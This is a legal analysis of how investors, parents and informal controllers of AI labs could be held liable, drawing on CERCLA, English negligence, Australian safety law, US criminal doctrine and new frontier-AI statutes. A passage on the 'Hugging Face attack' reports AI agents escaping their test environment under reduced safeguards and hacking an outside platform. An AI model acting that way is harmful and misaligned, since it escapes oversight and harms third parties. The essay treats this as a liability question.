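Some safety laws reach outsiders without any licensing or vetting, unlike the rules for banks and casinos. They make people liable for running a dangerous activity, so a court looks for the person who made the decisions about the danger, regardless of formal roles at the company.

### The plant at Muskegon

The leading American case concerns a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, bought the business in 1965 through a wholly owned subsidiary, Ott Chemical, and sold it in 1972. State officials later found thousands of leaking and exploding drums of waste there. Under CERCLA, the 1980 law often called Superfund, the federal government can clean up such a site and recover the cost from anyone who owned or operated it when the waste was dumped. Ott no longer existed by the time the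 government sued, so the dispute was about CPC's liability.

The trial judge held CPC liable because it had taken an active part in Ott's business. An appeal court disagreed by seven votes to six, holding that CPC could be liable only if there were grounds to disregard Ott's separate legal existence. Justice David Souter (1998) rejected both approaches for a unanimous Supreme Court in *United States v. Bestfoods*. A parent company is not liable merely because it owns all of a subsidiary and chooses its board. But anyone who operates a polluting facility is liable, even a business partner or "a saboteur who sneaks into the facility at night". For this purpose, an operator is someone who manages, directs or conducts operations *specifically related to pollution*, such as disposing of waste or deciding how to comply with environmental rules. The trial judge should therefore have asked whether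 CPC ran the plant rather than whether it ran Ott.

Every parent company supervises its subsidiaries to some extent, so Souter had to distinguish supervision from running a plant. The closing part of his opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, treats monitoring performance, supervising budgets and setting general policies as normal for an investor. A parent becomes an operator when its agent's dealings with the plant are, in degree and detail, "eccentric under accepted norms of parental oversight".

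Souter's example was an agent with "no hat to wear but the parent's hat", meaning someone who works for the parent and holds no post at the subsidiary. When a person holds posts at both companies, courts presume that he was acting for the subsidiary when he dealt with its affairs. That presumption does not apply to an agent with no post at the subsidiary, so under *Bestfoods* his acts are easier to attribute to the parent. This differs from company law, where a lack of office usually helps an informal controller.

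### Williams and Hinerfeld

CPC had an agent of this kind, its environmental affairs director, G.R.D. Williams, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider his role. *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) reports that Williams had advised Ott to delay spending on pollution controls and not to tell regulators about a costly treatment option. He had also written memos demanding that Ott get his approval for all environmental decisions. But Honigman's *Federal Court Holds Parent Corporation Not Liable At Ott-Story Site* reports that Ott generally ignored him, and in 2001 the court held that CPC was not an operator. That apparently left the federal and state governments unable to recover most of the roughly $90 million they had spent on the site.

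Norman Hinerfeld was executive vice-president of Kayser-Roth but held no post at its subsidiary Stamina Mills, which ran a textile mill in Rhode Island. When people complained that the mill's soap was polluting a river, Hinerfeld ordered cost studies and rejected a treatment lagoon. He approved a cleaning system that used the solvent trichloroethylene because it was the cheapest option that would work. The solvent later turned up in nearby household wells.

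Before *Bestfoods*, a judge had held Kayser-Roth liable, citing its general control over Stamina Mills, which, for example, needed Kayser-Roth's approval for any capital spending above $5,000. After *Bestfoods*, Kayser-Roth asked the courts to release it from future cleanup bills, including a new claim for $4.1 million plus interest. Judge Lipez (2001), in *United States of America v. Kayser-Roth Corporation*, agreed that the old reasoning was wrong but refused, because liability depended on control over pollution and Hinerfeld had exercised that control.

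### An operator of an AI lab

CERCLA covers hazardous substances, so it would not apply to a dangerous model. But a legislature could borrow its test and define an operator as anyone who manages, directs or conducts a lab's operations specifically related to severe risks, or who decides how the lab complies with safety rules. Decisions about evaluation, security and release would replace decisions about waste. The legislature would also have to say what an operator must pay for, since CERCLA mainly covers cleanup costs and does not compensate injured people.

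Under such a law, an investor could be liable if its executive chose a cheap set of biological tests over a thorough one, or chose a weak system for protecting the model's weights. Such an executive would resemble Hinerfeld. An investor's safety adviser whose emails the lab ignored would resemble Williams.

One of CPC's employees told Ott's workers how to make a chemical, down to the temperature and pressure. Cannon and Michaels explain that the court compared him to a consultant because Ott's own staff ran the process and its managers had authorised it. A cloud company's engineers who recommended settings for a training run would probably avoid liability for the same reason.

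The biggest gap in these laws is control over money. In *Schiavone v. Pearce*, another case in the survey, a parent company controlled its subsidiary's capital spending, including improvements to a contaminated plant, and the court considered this normal. An investor who refused to pay for another month of testing could therefore argue that it was only supervising a budget, even though the model would be just as untested as if the investor had ordered its release. Google's revenue targets for Anthropic would be even further from operating the lab.

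Investors could also avoid liability by staying out of safety decisions altogether. That is good if they would only have pressed the lab to hurry, but bad if they know more about the danger than the lab does. Researchers have found that subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose after *Bestfoods*, which is some evidence of this problem.

### A duty to the people harmed

English negligence law can reach a similar result without a special statute, and the people harmed can sue directly. David Chandler breathed in asbestos dust around 1960 while working for a subsidiary of Cape, an asbestos company. By the time he learned in 2007 that he had asbestosis, the subsidiary no longer existed and had left no insurance that would pay him, so he sued Cape. In *Chandler v Cape* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that Cape had owed him a duty of care, the first such ruling for a subsidiary's employee (discussed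 in Devereux Chambers' *Developments in parent company liability*). Cape knew more than its subsidiary about the dangers of asbestos, knew that the factory let dust escape, and had a group medical adviser who worked on the problem.

The law does not ordinarily require people to stop others from causing harm, so the court needed a reason to make Cape responsible for its subsidiary's factory. The International Commission of Jurists (2019), which intervened in a later case, compared the reason to a parent's duty to take reasonable care that a child does not hurt anyone. Parents have that duty because they control the child and are responsible for it.

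In that later case, 1,826 Zambian villagers sued Konkola Copper Mines and its British parent, Vedanta, saying that Konkola's copper mine had poisoned their water. The UK Supreme Court's *Vedanta Resources PLC and another (Appellants) v Lungowe and others (Respondents)* (2019) explains that a claim against a parent depends on what the parent did, and is not a separate kind of negligence with its own test. As quoted in UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, Lord Briggs asked how far the parent had used its opportunity to take over, intervene in, control, supervise or advise the management of the relevant operations. The court allowed the case to go ahead in England.

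In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), the same court considered a claim by thousands of Nigerian villagers against Shell's parent company over oil pollution. The Court of Appeal had blocked the claim, and Corporate Law and Governance (2021) notes that the Supreme Court criticised the lower court for concentrating too much on whether the parent controlled the subsidiary. The question was how far the parent had taken over or shared the management of the relevant activity (here, the pipelines). Control might help to prove that, but a parent can control a subsidiary without managing its pipelines, or have its own staff manage them while the subsidiary stays formally independent.

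The villagers' lawyers had argued that a parent could take on a duty in four ways, which Stevens & Bolton's *Supreme Court hands down landmark ruling on Jurisdiction and Parent Company Liability* sets out:

- taking over the management of the activity, or sharing it;
- giving bad advice, or issuing bad safety policies that the subsidiary followed as a matter of course;
- issuing safety policies and taking active steps to make the subsidiary carry them out;
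- claiming to supervise the subsidiary, even if it did not.

ESCR-Net's *Okpabi and others (Appellants) v. Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another (Respondents)* reports that the court found an arguable case that Shell had shared management and had enforced its own policies. The court relied partly on internal documents, which suggested that Shell's companies took formal decisions only after executives in the group's business lines had advised on them and consented. An AI lab's board minutes might similarly record approval of a release that someone else had already decided on.

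*Vedanta* and *Okpabi* are weaker authority than *Chandler* because in both the court decided only that the claim was arguable. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability, according to BHR Law's *Lungowe v Vedanta*. The villagers in *Okpabi* filed their claim against Shell in 2015, and there is still no final judgment on whether the parent company owed them a duty.

### Parents, promises and AI labs

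The English test might apply to Google DeepMind, for example. Suppose a committee at Alphabet chose the safety tests for a model built by DeepMind Technologies, its English subsidiary, and decided when the results were good enough for release. People harmed by the model could argue that Alphabet had shared the management of testing and release. Section 251(3) of the Companies Act, which exempts a parent from a shadow director's general duties, would not protect Alphabet, because it would owe this duty of care to the people harmed and not to its subsidiary. Similarly, if Alphabet's staff ran the system that guarded the model's weights and thieves got through it, claimants would cite the staff's role as evidence that Alphabet had shared the management of security.

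A parent company may also owe a duty because it claimed to supervise something and then failed to do so, according to Leigh Day, the law firm that represented the Nigerian villagers. AI companies publish documents about how they manage severe risks. A parent that told the public it reviewed every dangerous model in its group could find it hard to argue later that its subsidiary had acted independently. Musk's statement that SpaceX could reclaim its computers if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity is weaker evidence of a duty, because keeping the right to take back the computers is not the same as claiming to supervise Anthropic.

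### Due diligence in Australia

Australia's model work health and safety law, unlike either of these rules, sets out what a controller must do before an accident. Every state and territory except Victoria has adopted it in some form. A business must protect its workers, and other people whom its work puts at risk, as far as is reasonably practicable. Section 27 requires each of its officers to exercise *due diligence* to ensure that it does. The duty is personal, and a court can convict an officer even if the business has not been convicted.

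The section lists six things an officer must take reasonable steps to do. Each has a fairly obvious equivalent at an AI lab:

| The officer's duty under section 27 | An equivalent at an AI lab |
| --- | --- |
| Keep up-to-date knowledge of health and safety matters | Follow research on what models can do and how safeguards fail |
| Understand the business's operations and their hazards | Know which models the lab is training or using internally, and what they could help someone do |
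| Make sure the business has, and uses, resources and processes to reduce risks | Give evaluation and security teams enough staff, computing power and time |
| Make sure it can receive information about incidents and hazards, and respond in time | Get failed tests and security breaches to people who can delay a release |
| Make sure it has, and carries out, processes for meeting its legal duties | Follow the lab's published safety plan and report incidents to the authorities |
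| Verify that the business is really providing and using all this | Check test records before a release instead of accepting a manager's word |

Under the model law as first drafted, an officer who recklessly exposed someone to a risk of death or serious injury faced up to five years in prison and a fine of up to A$600,000. The maximum fine was A$300,000 if the officer exposed someone to that risk without being reckless, and A$100,000 for other breaches. Many of these penalties have since gone up. Creating the risk is enough, so prosecutors do not have to wait for an injury. That would be a major advantage over *Bestfoods* and *Chandler* if a legislature copied the section for AI. The existing act mainly covers dangers from work, so a court might well refuse to apply it to an attack that a stranger carried out months after a model's release.

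### Kenoss

The duty covers only officers in the company-law sense, such as people who help make decisions about the whole or a substantial part of a business. A prosecution in Canberra showed how narrow this definition is. In March 2012 Michael Booth, a truck driver, was delivering material to a storage site used by the road-building company Kenoss Contractors when his truck came too close to a low power line and he was electrocuted. Prosecutors charged Kenoss and its project manager, Munir Al-Hasani, whom they accused of failing in an officer's duty.

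The local Industrial Court convicted Kenoss in 2015 and fined it A$1.1 million, although the company was already in liquidation. The court acquitted Al-Hasani, whom prosecutors had charged as an officer rather than under the lighter duty the act puts on ordinary workers. Chief Magistrate Lorraine Walker accepted that he had a lot of responsibility for the project, and indicated that he would have failed the due diligence test if it had applied to him. But she looked at his role in the whole company, not just in the work that killed Booth, and the prosecutors had not proved that he could commit the company's money, hire and fire its staff or help decide which contracts it pursued.

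An AI lab's head of biological testing could escape section 27 for the same reason. She might have cut the tests short herself, and be the only person who knew they were unfinished, without taking part in decisions about the lab's business as a whole. So although the Australian duty is about safety, a court must first consider the person's general role in the company, which *Bestfoods* and *Okpabi* don't require.

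### Dana's one decision

Dana would have great difficulty defending herself under a law modelled on *Bestfoods*. She told the lab to release a particular model before it had finished a particular safety test, which is much more specific than a general policy of launching quickly. Management did as she said, so she cannot use the argument that worked for CPC. If she was acting for her computing firm, the firm could be an operator as well. Her best defence is that management still made the decision, as Ott's managers did when they agreed to make CPC's chemicals. But Dana decided whether to release the model early, which goes beyond a consultant's role of explaining how to do something.

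Her earlier advice would help a claimant less if it was purely commercial, such as a suggestion to launch before a trade show. But the advice would not have to prove a habit. The case against Kayser-Roth centred on Hinerfeld's choice of solvent, though the judges also mentioned his part in settling a pollution lawsuit.

In England, people harmed by the model could argue that Dana had shared the management of its release. The court in *Vedanta* relied on ordinary negligence principles, which apply to individuals as well as parent companies. IoD Ireland's *Parent Company Liability for a Subsidiary's Operations* describes an Irish case in which a company's owner was personally liable to an injured employee. The owner had put an untrained person in charge of a dangerous machine and given inadequate instructions. Dana may know less about biology than the lab does, which would make her unlike Cape,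 but Lord Briggs treated the facts of *Chandler* as examples, not requirements. The claimants would also have to persuade a court that her responsibility extended to a third person's use of the model to make the weapon, which would be harder.

In Australia, Dana is more likely to count as an officer than Al-Hasani was, because of her part in the release decisions. If she does, she had a duty to make sure that the lab used its own testing process, and she instead told it not to.

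The tests of general control in company and merger law fit Dana poorly because she decides only one kind of question. Under those tests, it helps her that management sets prices, hires staff and raises money without her. That is irrelevant under an operator test. If CPC had decided where the waste went, it could not have defended itself by showing that Ott chose its own customers.

The same narrowness protects people with much more power than Dana. Someone who owned a whole lab, appointed its board and never mentioned safety would not be an operator, even if everyone there knew that she hated delays. Dana could also have achieved the same result with less legal risk by saying nothing about the biological tests and warning the lab that she would suspend its computers unless it had a new product on sale by June. Management might have skipped the tests to meet the deadline, but she could call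 the deadline a supplier's commercial demand, and a claimant would have to prove that she was directing the release.

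## When can an individual be sued or prosecuted for harm done by a company's AI?

Under ordinary tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, anyone who directs or takes part in a wrongful act is liable for it along with the company, whether or not they hold office there. Victims don't need a special statute like the one behind *Bestfoods*. If a haulage manager orders a driver to take out a lorry with failed brakes, the people it hits can sue the driver, the manager and the company.

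### Directing a wrong

The California Supreme Court applied this rule to a board's decision in *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). Frances T. lived in a Los Angeles housing complex with a crime problem and had put up extra outside lights. The directors of the owners' association ordered her to take them down. She switched them off, and that night an intruder attacked her at home. Although a criminal had done the immediate harm, the court let her sue the directors personally because they allegedly knew of the danger and made the decision that exposed her to it.

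In *White v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2005), a Florida appeal court explained that a claimant suing an individual over harm done by a business must prove that person's own fault, and that "general administrative responsibility" is not enough. Someone harmed by an AI lab's model who sues one of the lab's investors would therefore have to identify what the investor did about that model, and show that it was wrongful given what the investor knew or should have known.

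American courts often judge people who order others to act by the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of case law. Under section 877, a person is liable for ordering or inducing conduct if she knows, or should know, of circumstances that would make it wrongful if she did it herself. English law requires more. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), the UK Supreme Court cleared two directors whose clothing company had infringed a trade mark. The company was liable whatever it knew, but the directors could share that liability only if they knew the essential facts that made its conduct wrongful.

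### The case against Sam Altman

On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman in state court. Altman holds a formal position at OpenAI, but Florida's case against him depends largely on his own actions, so a ruling would also matter to people who control AI labs informally.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. In December 2022 he allegedly assured the board that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, although it had not approved some of them. In 2023 he allegedly cited legal advice that a new model didn't need a safety review, but OpenAI's general counsel said he was "confused where sam got that impression".

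The allegation closest to Dana's case concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned that Google was about to launch a model, moved its own launch to the day before, and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation. The complaint alleges that when safety staff demanded more time, Altman "personally overruled them". This is a specific act involving a specific model, whereas the broader allegation that he "generally controlled, directed, approved, and ratified" OpenAI's conduct would probably not support a negligence claim alone.

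Much of this evidence is second-hand. Florida alleges everything except the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief", and takes many of the incidents from a *New Yorker* article. The complaint also has a problem with causation. Phoenix Ikner killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025 after asking ChatGPT about guns and crowds, but he is not among the five GPT-4o users the complaint lists as having come to harm or hurt other people. To hold Altman liable for those deaths on the ground that he rushed GPT-4o, Florida would have to prove that Ikner used that model and that more testing would have changed its answers.

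Nine of the ten claims name Altman. Four are under Florida's consumer protection act, and the other five are for negligence, gross negligence, public nuisance and two kinds of strict product liability. The tenth, for fraud, is against OpenAI alone. The product claims may fit Altman poorly, because strict liability usually applies to businesses that make or sell a product.

The consumer claims look more promising. In 2014 a Florida appeal court accepted that an individual who knew about a company's deceptive practice could be liable if he either took part in it or had authority to control it. Under similar federal law, judges have inferred that authority from active involvement in a company's affairs and policymaking. An outsider could be involved in this way too. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

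The only ruling in the lawsuit so far is on which court should hear it. The defendants moved the case to federal court. *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (Breckenridge, 2026) reports that Florida asked the judge to send it back. She did so in September because she lacked jurisdiction, according to *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). No decision on Altman's personal liability had emerged by early December.

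On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. It would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The request covers Altman as well as the company (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Injunctions of this kind also bind anyone who knows about the order and acts in concert with the defendants. If the court granted it, an investor who helped OpenAI defy it could be in contempt of court, even if the investor was not a defendant.

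### Unnamed investors

Several bereaved families in California have also sued Altman personally. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT make the same accusation as Florida about the launch of GPT-4o. Their original complaint also included up to ten unnamed investors as defendants, alleging that they had pressed OpenAI to speed up the launch knowing this would cut testing short. California lets plaintiffs sue people they cannot yet identify and add the names later.

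This is very close to an allegation against Dana. But to prove it, the family would need a message or a witness connecting a particular investor to that launch. Evidence that investors generally wanted OpenAI to grow quickly would not be enough.

OpenAI also disputes that anyone committed a tort. In three private lawsuits over the Florida State shooting, it told a federal court that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts accept those arguments, Altman and any investors will benefit too, because nobody can be liable for directing an act that was not wrongful.

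### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over OpenAI's safeguards. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) and *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) both describe it only as a lawsuit against OpenAI. Alabama had opened its own investigation in August. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) names Altman in its title, but the subpoena demands a response from the company.

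It may be harder to hold an individual responsible for this attack than for a rushed launch. Slabe (2026) recounts in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that the agents were running with reduced safeguards when they escaped their test environment, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. A claimant would have to find out who chose those safeguards and whether that person should have foreseen an escape. An investor who had merely asked for the test results by Friday would have done far less than direct the attack.

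### Responsible corporate officers

Under one doctrine in American criminal law, a person can be convicted of an offence without taking part in it or knowing about it. The doctrine began with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a company in Buffalo, New York, that repackaged drugs and sold them under its own label. After the company shipped adulterated and mislabelled drugs, a jury convicted Dotterweich but not the company. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, holding that food and drug law covered anyone with a "responsible share" in the illegal shipment.

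The Supreme Court explained the doctrine more fully in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him, but the problem was still there when they returned two months later. Park said he had delegated the matter to reliable subordinates. The court upheld his conviction and $250 fine because his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, and he had failed to do so.

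A defendant can argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation. If he produces some evidence of this, prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent it. Delegating the work does not make him powerless, especially if he had warning that his subordinates were failing.

The doctrine mainly applies to *public welfare offences*, which are breaches of laws that protect people from dangers such as bad food and pollution. Penalties are usually modest, but two executives of an Iowa egg business each received three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak in 2010. An appeal court upheld their sentences in 2016.

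Courts have applied the doctrine at least once to someone without a corporate post. James Hong controlled the finances of Avion, a wastewater company in Virginia, and played a substantial part in running it, but he had carefully avoided becoming an officer. Avion used a filter that could not treat its waste properly and discharged the waste into Richmond's sewers. Hong argued that he could not be a "responsible corporate officer" because he was not an officer. In 2001 a federal appeals court rejected this argument and upheld a three-year prison sentence. It considered his title irrelevant and asked whether his relationship to the company made it appropriate to punish him for failing to prevent the violations.

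Hong's case is the best American precedent for prosecuting an informal controller, but prosecutors would still need an offence to charge. The Clean Water Act made Avion's discharges a crime. No comparable federal statute makes it a crime to release an AI model before testing it properly, and California's SB 53 carries only civil penalties.

### Consent, connivance and senior managers

Under many British statutes, when a company commits an offence, an individual who consented to or connived at it is also guilty. *Consent* means knowing the material facts and agreeing to go ahead. *Connivance* means knowing what is going on and saying nothing. Some statutes, including the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, also cover neglect.

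These provisions usually cover only a director, manager, secretary or similar officer, or a person purporting to act as one. Judges read that list narrowly. In *R v Boal* (1992), the assistant general manager of Foyles, a London bookshop, had pleaded guilty to fire safety offences committed while he was in charge of the shop. The Court of Appeal quashed his convictions because "manager" meant someone with real power to decide the company's policy and strategy. Dana has more power than he had, but a prosecutor would still have to show that she falls within the list, probably by proving that she was a de facto director.

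The Health and Safety at Work Act also has a broader rule. Under section 36, if one person commits an offence because of the "act or default of some other person", the other person is guilty as well. The section does not require the other person to hold office, so it would cover Dana if the lab's release broke the act and she had caused the breach. The act protects the public as well as workers, but as with Australia's version, a court might not apply it to a stranger's misuse of a model.

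Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 defines senior managers by what they do, but it uses the definition to make companies criminally liable. Prosecutors previously had to show that a person who represented a company's "directing mind and will" had committed the crime, which was difficult at large firms. Under section 196, a company is guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing a substantial part of the company's activities, or in deciding how that part is managed. A government bill introduced in 2025 proposed extending the rule to all crimes.

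Dana could conceivably count as a senior manager even without a title, because releases are a substantial part of the lab's activities. But the rule would only make the lab guilty of a crime Dana had committed, so it would not make her guilty of the lab's crimes.

### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and former public policy adviser in Australia, proposed a new criminal offence after the Hugging Face attack. Slabe argues that if a person had done what the AI agents did, they would have committed several crimes. But an AI system isn't a legal person, and the usual rules for convicting a company require a human with a guilty mind.

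His model is section 199 of the same 2023 act, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Under Slabe's version, prosecutors would have to prove two things:

- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by the statute; and
- the defendant developed and deployed that system, whether publicly or only inside the company.

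The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it. Slabe puts this burden on the company because it has the evidence. He expects few convictions but hopes the offence would change how labs treat risk.

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes instead that an AI system's conduct be attributed to the company that controls and benefits from it, as if the system were an employee. Slabe objects that a company's precautions would then not affect its guilt. Prosecutors would also have to match the system's behaviour to an existing crime and find a way to infer a guilty mind. Slabe sympathises with strict liability in tort, where the aim is compensation, but thinks that convicting a careful company would weaken the condemnation a conviction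 is meant to express.

Slabe's offence would cover Dana's lab but hardly Dana herself. If the model helped someone make a biological weapon, prosecutors could show that the lab had developed and deployed the model. The lab would then have to defend its precautions, and Dana's order to launch before the tests were finished would probably defeat that defence. Although the lab would be guilty largely because of her order, Dana could not be a defendant because she neither developed nor deployed the model.

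Slabe argues that a conviction also affects the people behind a company, including shareholders whose capital is at risk. Dana would bear a fifth of any fall in the lab's value. If a $500 million fine reduced the lab's value by the same amount, she would lose $100 million on paper. That might be less than her computing firm earned from the launch. A supplier with no shares would lose nothing unless the lab cut its spending on computers.

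Slabe could add a consent or connivance clause, but the usual list of officers in such a clause would not cover Dana. Under ordinary accessory law in England, anyone who procures a crime can be guilty of it, whether or not they hold a post, but they must know the facts that make the act criminal. Dana knew that the tests were unfinished, but not that the model would help an attacker. Accessory law would work much better with an offence of releasing a model before completing a required test, because she knew every fact that mattered to that offence when she gave the order.

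### A board that could have refused

Participation in a tort fits Dana best of these rules, because her order was so specific. A victim would first have to show that the release was negligent towards the people it hurt, and then that Dana's instruction caused the release.

Dana would argue that the directors and officers were free to refuse. That does not clear her by itself, because one harmful act can have several legal causes, and a person who induces negligence can share liability with the people who carry it out. But their freedom to refuse makes causation harder to prove. If the chief executive had already decided to launch that week, her instruction changed nothing. The victim would want evidence that management had planned to wait, such as a release calendar showing the launch was moved up after she called.

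The victim would also have to prove that waiting would have prevented the harm. Suppose there was a 60% chance that management would have finished the tests if she had not given her instruction, a 70% chance that the tests would then have revealed the danger, and an 80% chance that the lab would then have fixed it in time. Multiplying these gives about a 34% chance that waiting would have prevented the harm, and a civil claim normally requires more than 50%. A jury that considered each step separately might still find for the victim, because each is more likely than not. If skipping the tests were a regulatory offence, a prosecutor would not have to prove the last two steps.

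The attacker's own decision is a further obstacle, especially in a prosecution for manslaughter. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords cleared a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for someone who injected himself and died. It held that the victim's free and informed choice broke the chain of causation. An English court could reason similarly about a terrorist who chose to use a model. This argument would help Dana less in a negligence claim, because the test she cut short was meant to detect that kind of misuse.

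If a legislature made early release a public welfare offence, the directors might say that they were powerless because Dana could have suspended the lab's computers. *Park* offers little support for that defence, because fear of a supplier did not make it impossible for them to refuse and accept the commercial loss. Dana would also claim to be powerless, because she had no vote on the release. Prosecutors could answer that management had followed her advice for two years, and that she could have prevented the violation by telling management to wait.

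## Whom do the frontier AI laws bind?

Most of the rules discussed so far are older than frontier AI or deal with other industries. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws written for frontier labs, and members of Congress, a campaign group and a policy writer have drafted others. Most of these laws and drafts put duties on the *frontier developer*, roughly the company that trains a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, rather than on whoever decides when a lab releases a model. Whether a law covers Dana depends mainly on how it defines "frontier developer".

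### California's developer

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a public database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model.

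The act does not define "person". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* paraphrases it as "entities", and most of the duties, such as publishing a safety plan on a website, make sense only for an organisation. But American statutes normally use "person" for humans as well as companies, so an individual who trained a large enough model would probably be covered.

Even if a funder who told a lab to start a training run "initiated" it, the definition also requires that the same person used, or intends to use, the computing power. This suggests that the definition covers the lab, but not the funder or a firm that rented out the computers. Dana is more clearly outside it, because she gave advice about releases, which the definition does not mention.

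The act's definition of an *affiliate* fits Dana better, because it covers any person who controls the developer, directly or indirectly. But affiliates matter only for deciding whether a lab is a *large frontier developer*, meaning that it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. If Dana's lab earned $100 million and her computing firm earned $2 billion, her control would make the lab a large developer. This would add to the lab's duties without giving her any.

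Only California's attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties, and only from large frontier developers. The penalties can reach $1 million per violation. A large developer can be penalised for failing to follow its own safety plan. If that plan required biological tests before a release and Dana had the lab skip them, the attorney general could seek a penalty from the lab. For a lab just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

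The act's whistleblower protections might at least bring Dana's role to light. Employees who manage the risk of serious incidents can tell the attorney general about a substantial danger to the public, and the lab may not punish them for it. A large developer must also let these employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the lab does not have to share the report with that person. The act has no similar rule for outsiders, so if an employee reported that Dana had cut the tests short, nothing in the act would stop the chief executive from telling her.

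### New York's list of owners

New York's RAISE Act is the first of these laws that would require a developer to give Dana's name to a regulator. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out section 1428, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the statement must list only owners of 50% or more.

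If Dana owned 20% of a private lab, she would be on the list. She would drop off it if the lab went public, even if management kept obeying her. Investors who pass 5% of a listed company's voting shares already have to tell the federal securities regulator, which may be why New York requires less of listed labs.

Anthropic's share sale has had this effect. Amazon, whose stake is capped at 12%, would be far below the threshold. The section does not specify whether votes without matching ownership, like those of the founders' company, Founder LLC, count as a 50% interest. OpenAI would have to list Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation while it stays private.

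Section 1428 also covers only ownership, so a lab's list will leave out a supplier that holds no shares, however much the lab depends on it. SpaceX's computing contract with Anthropic, for example, would not put SpaceX on Anthropic's list. The list will also leave out a departed founder with loyal staff and an official who can block a merger.

Being listed also creates no safety duty, so Dana would not have to learn the results of the lab's tests or avoid interfering with the tests. Even the duty to report her stake falls on the lab, which can owe $1,000 for each day its statement is missing or false, or $365,000 for a full year. South Korea puts the equivalent duty on the named head of a business group.

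The list could still help someone investigating an accident. A regulator who knew that Dana owned a fifth of the lab might ask for her messages to management. But the only names the section requires the state to publish are those of developers that have filed, so victims might not see the owners' names.

### Illinois: a person can be a group

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those in the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2027, the Illinois law requires the same list of owners as New York's and imposes the same daily penalty.

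Unlike SB 53, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines "person", and includes individuals and any "group of persons acting in concert". A prosecutor could therefore argue that Dana and the lab's managers were together a frontier developer. The argument is weak because the group must have trained the model or initiated its training, and Dana acted with management only on releases. It would be stronger against an investor who planned a training run with a lab's executives, paid for it and supplied the computers. The definition's closing words cover only *nongovernmental* organisations, so a government agency that steered a lab would probably fall outside it.

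Illinois also requires an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor must assess the lab's internal controls, including whether the lab has given senior staff the power to carry out its safety plan. If those staff gave in whenever Dana called, a careful auditor could discover and would have reason to report it. The lab must publish the auditor's report, though it can redact trade secrets and some other information.

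The main penalties again apply only to the large frontier developer, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can seek them. The act gives victims no right to sue, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact, including the ordinary tort claims they might bring against Dana.

### The federal bill and its emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, appears at first to exclude individuals. It defines a frontier developer as an "entity" that has trained a frontier model or started training one, and an affiliate must also be an entity. The bill does not define "entity", but elsewhere it refers to "persons or entities" that own a lab, which suggests that an entity is not a human being.

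The definition of an affiliate has another gap. It covers control "through an intermediary", whereas California's also covers direct control. Read literally, it would include a parent that owned a lab through a holding company but not one that owned the lab's shares itself. This looks like a drafting mistake that Congress could easily correct.

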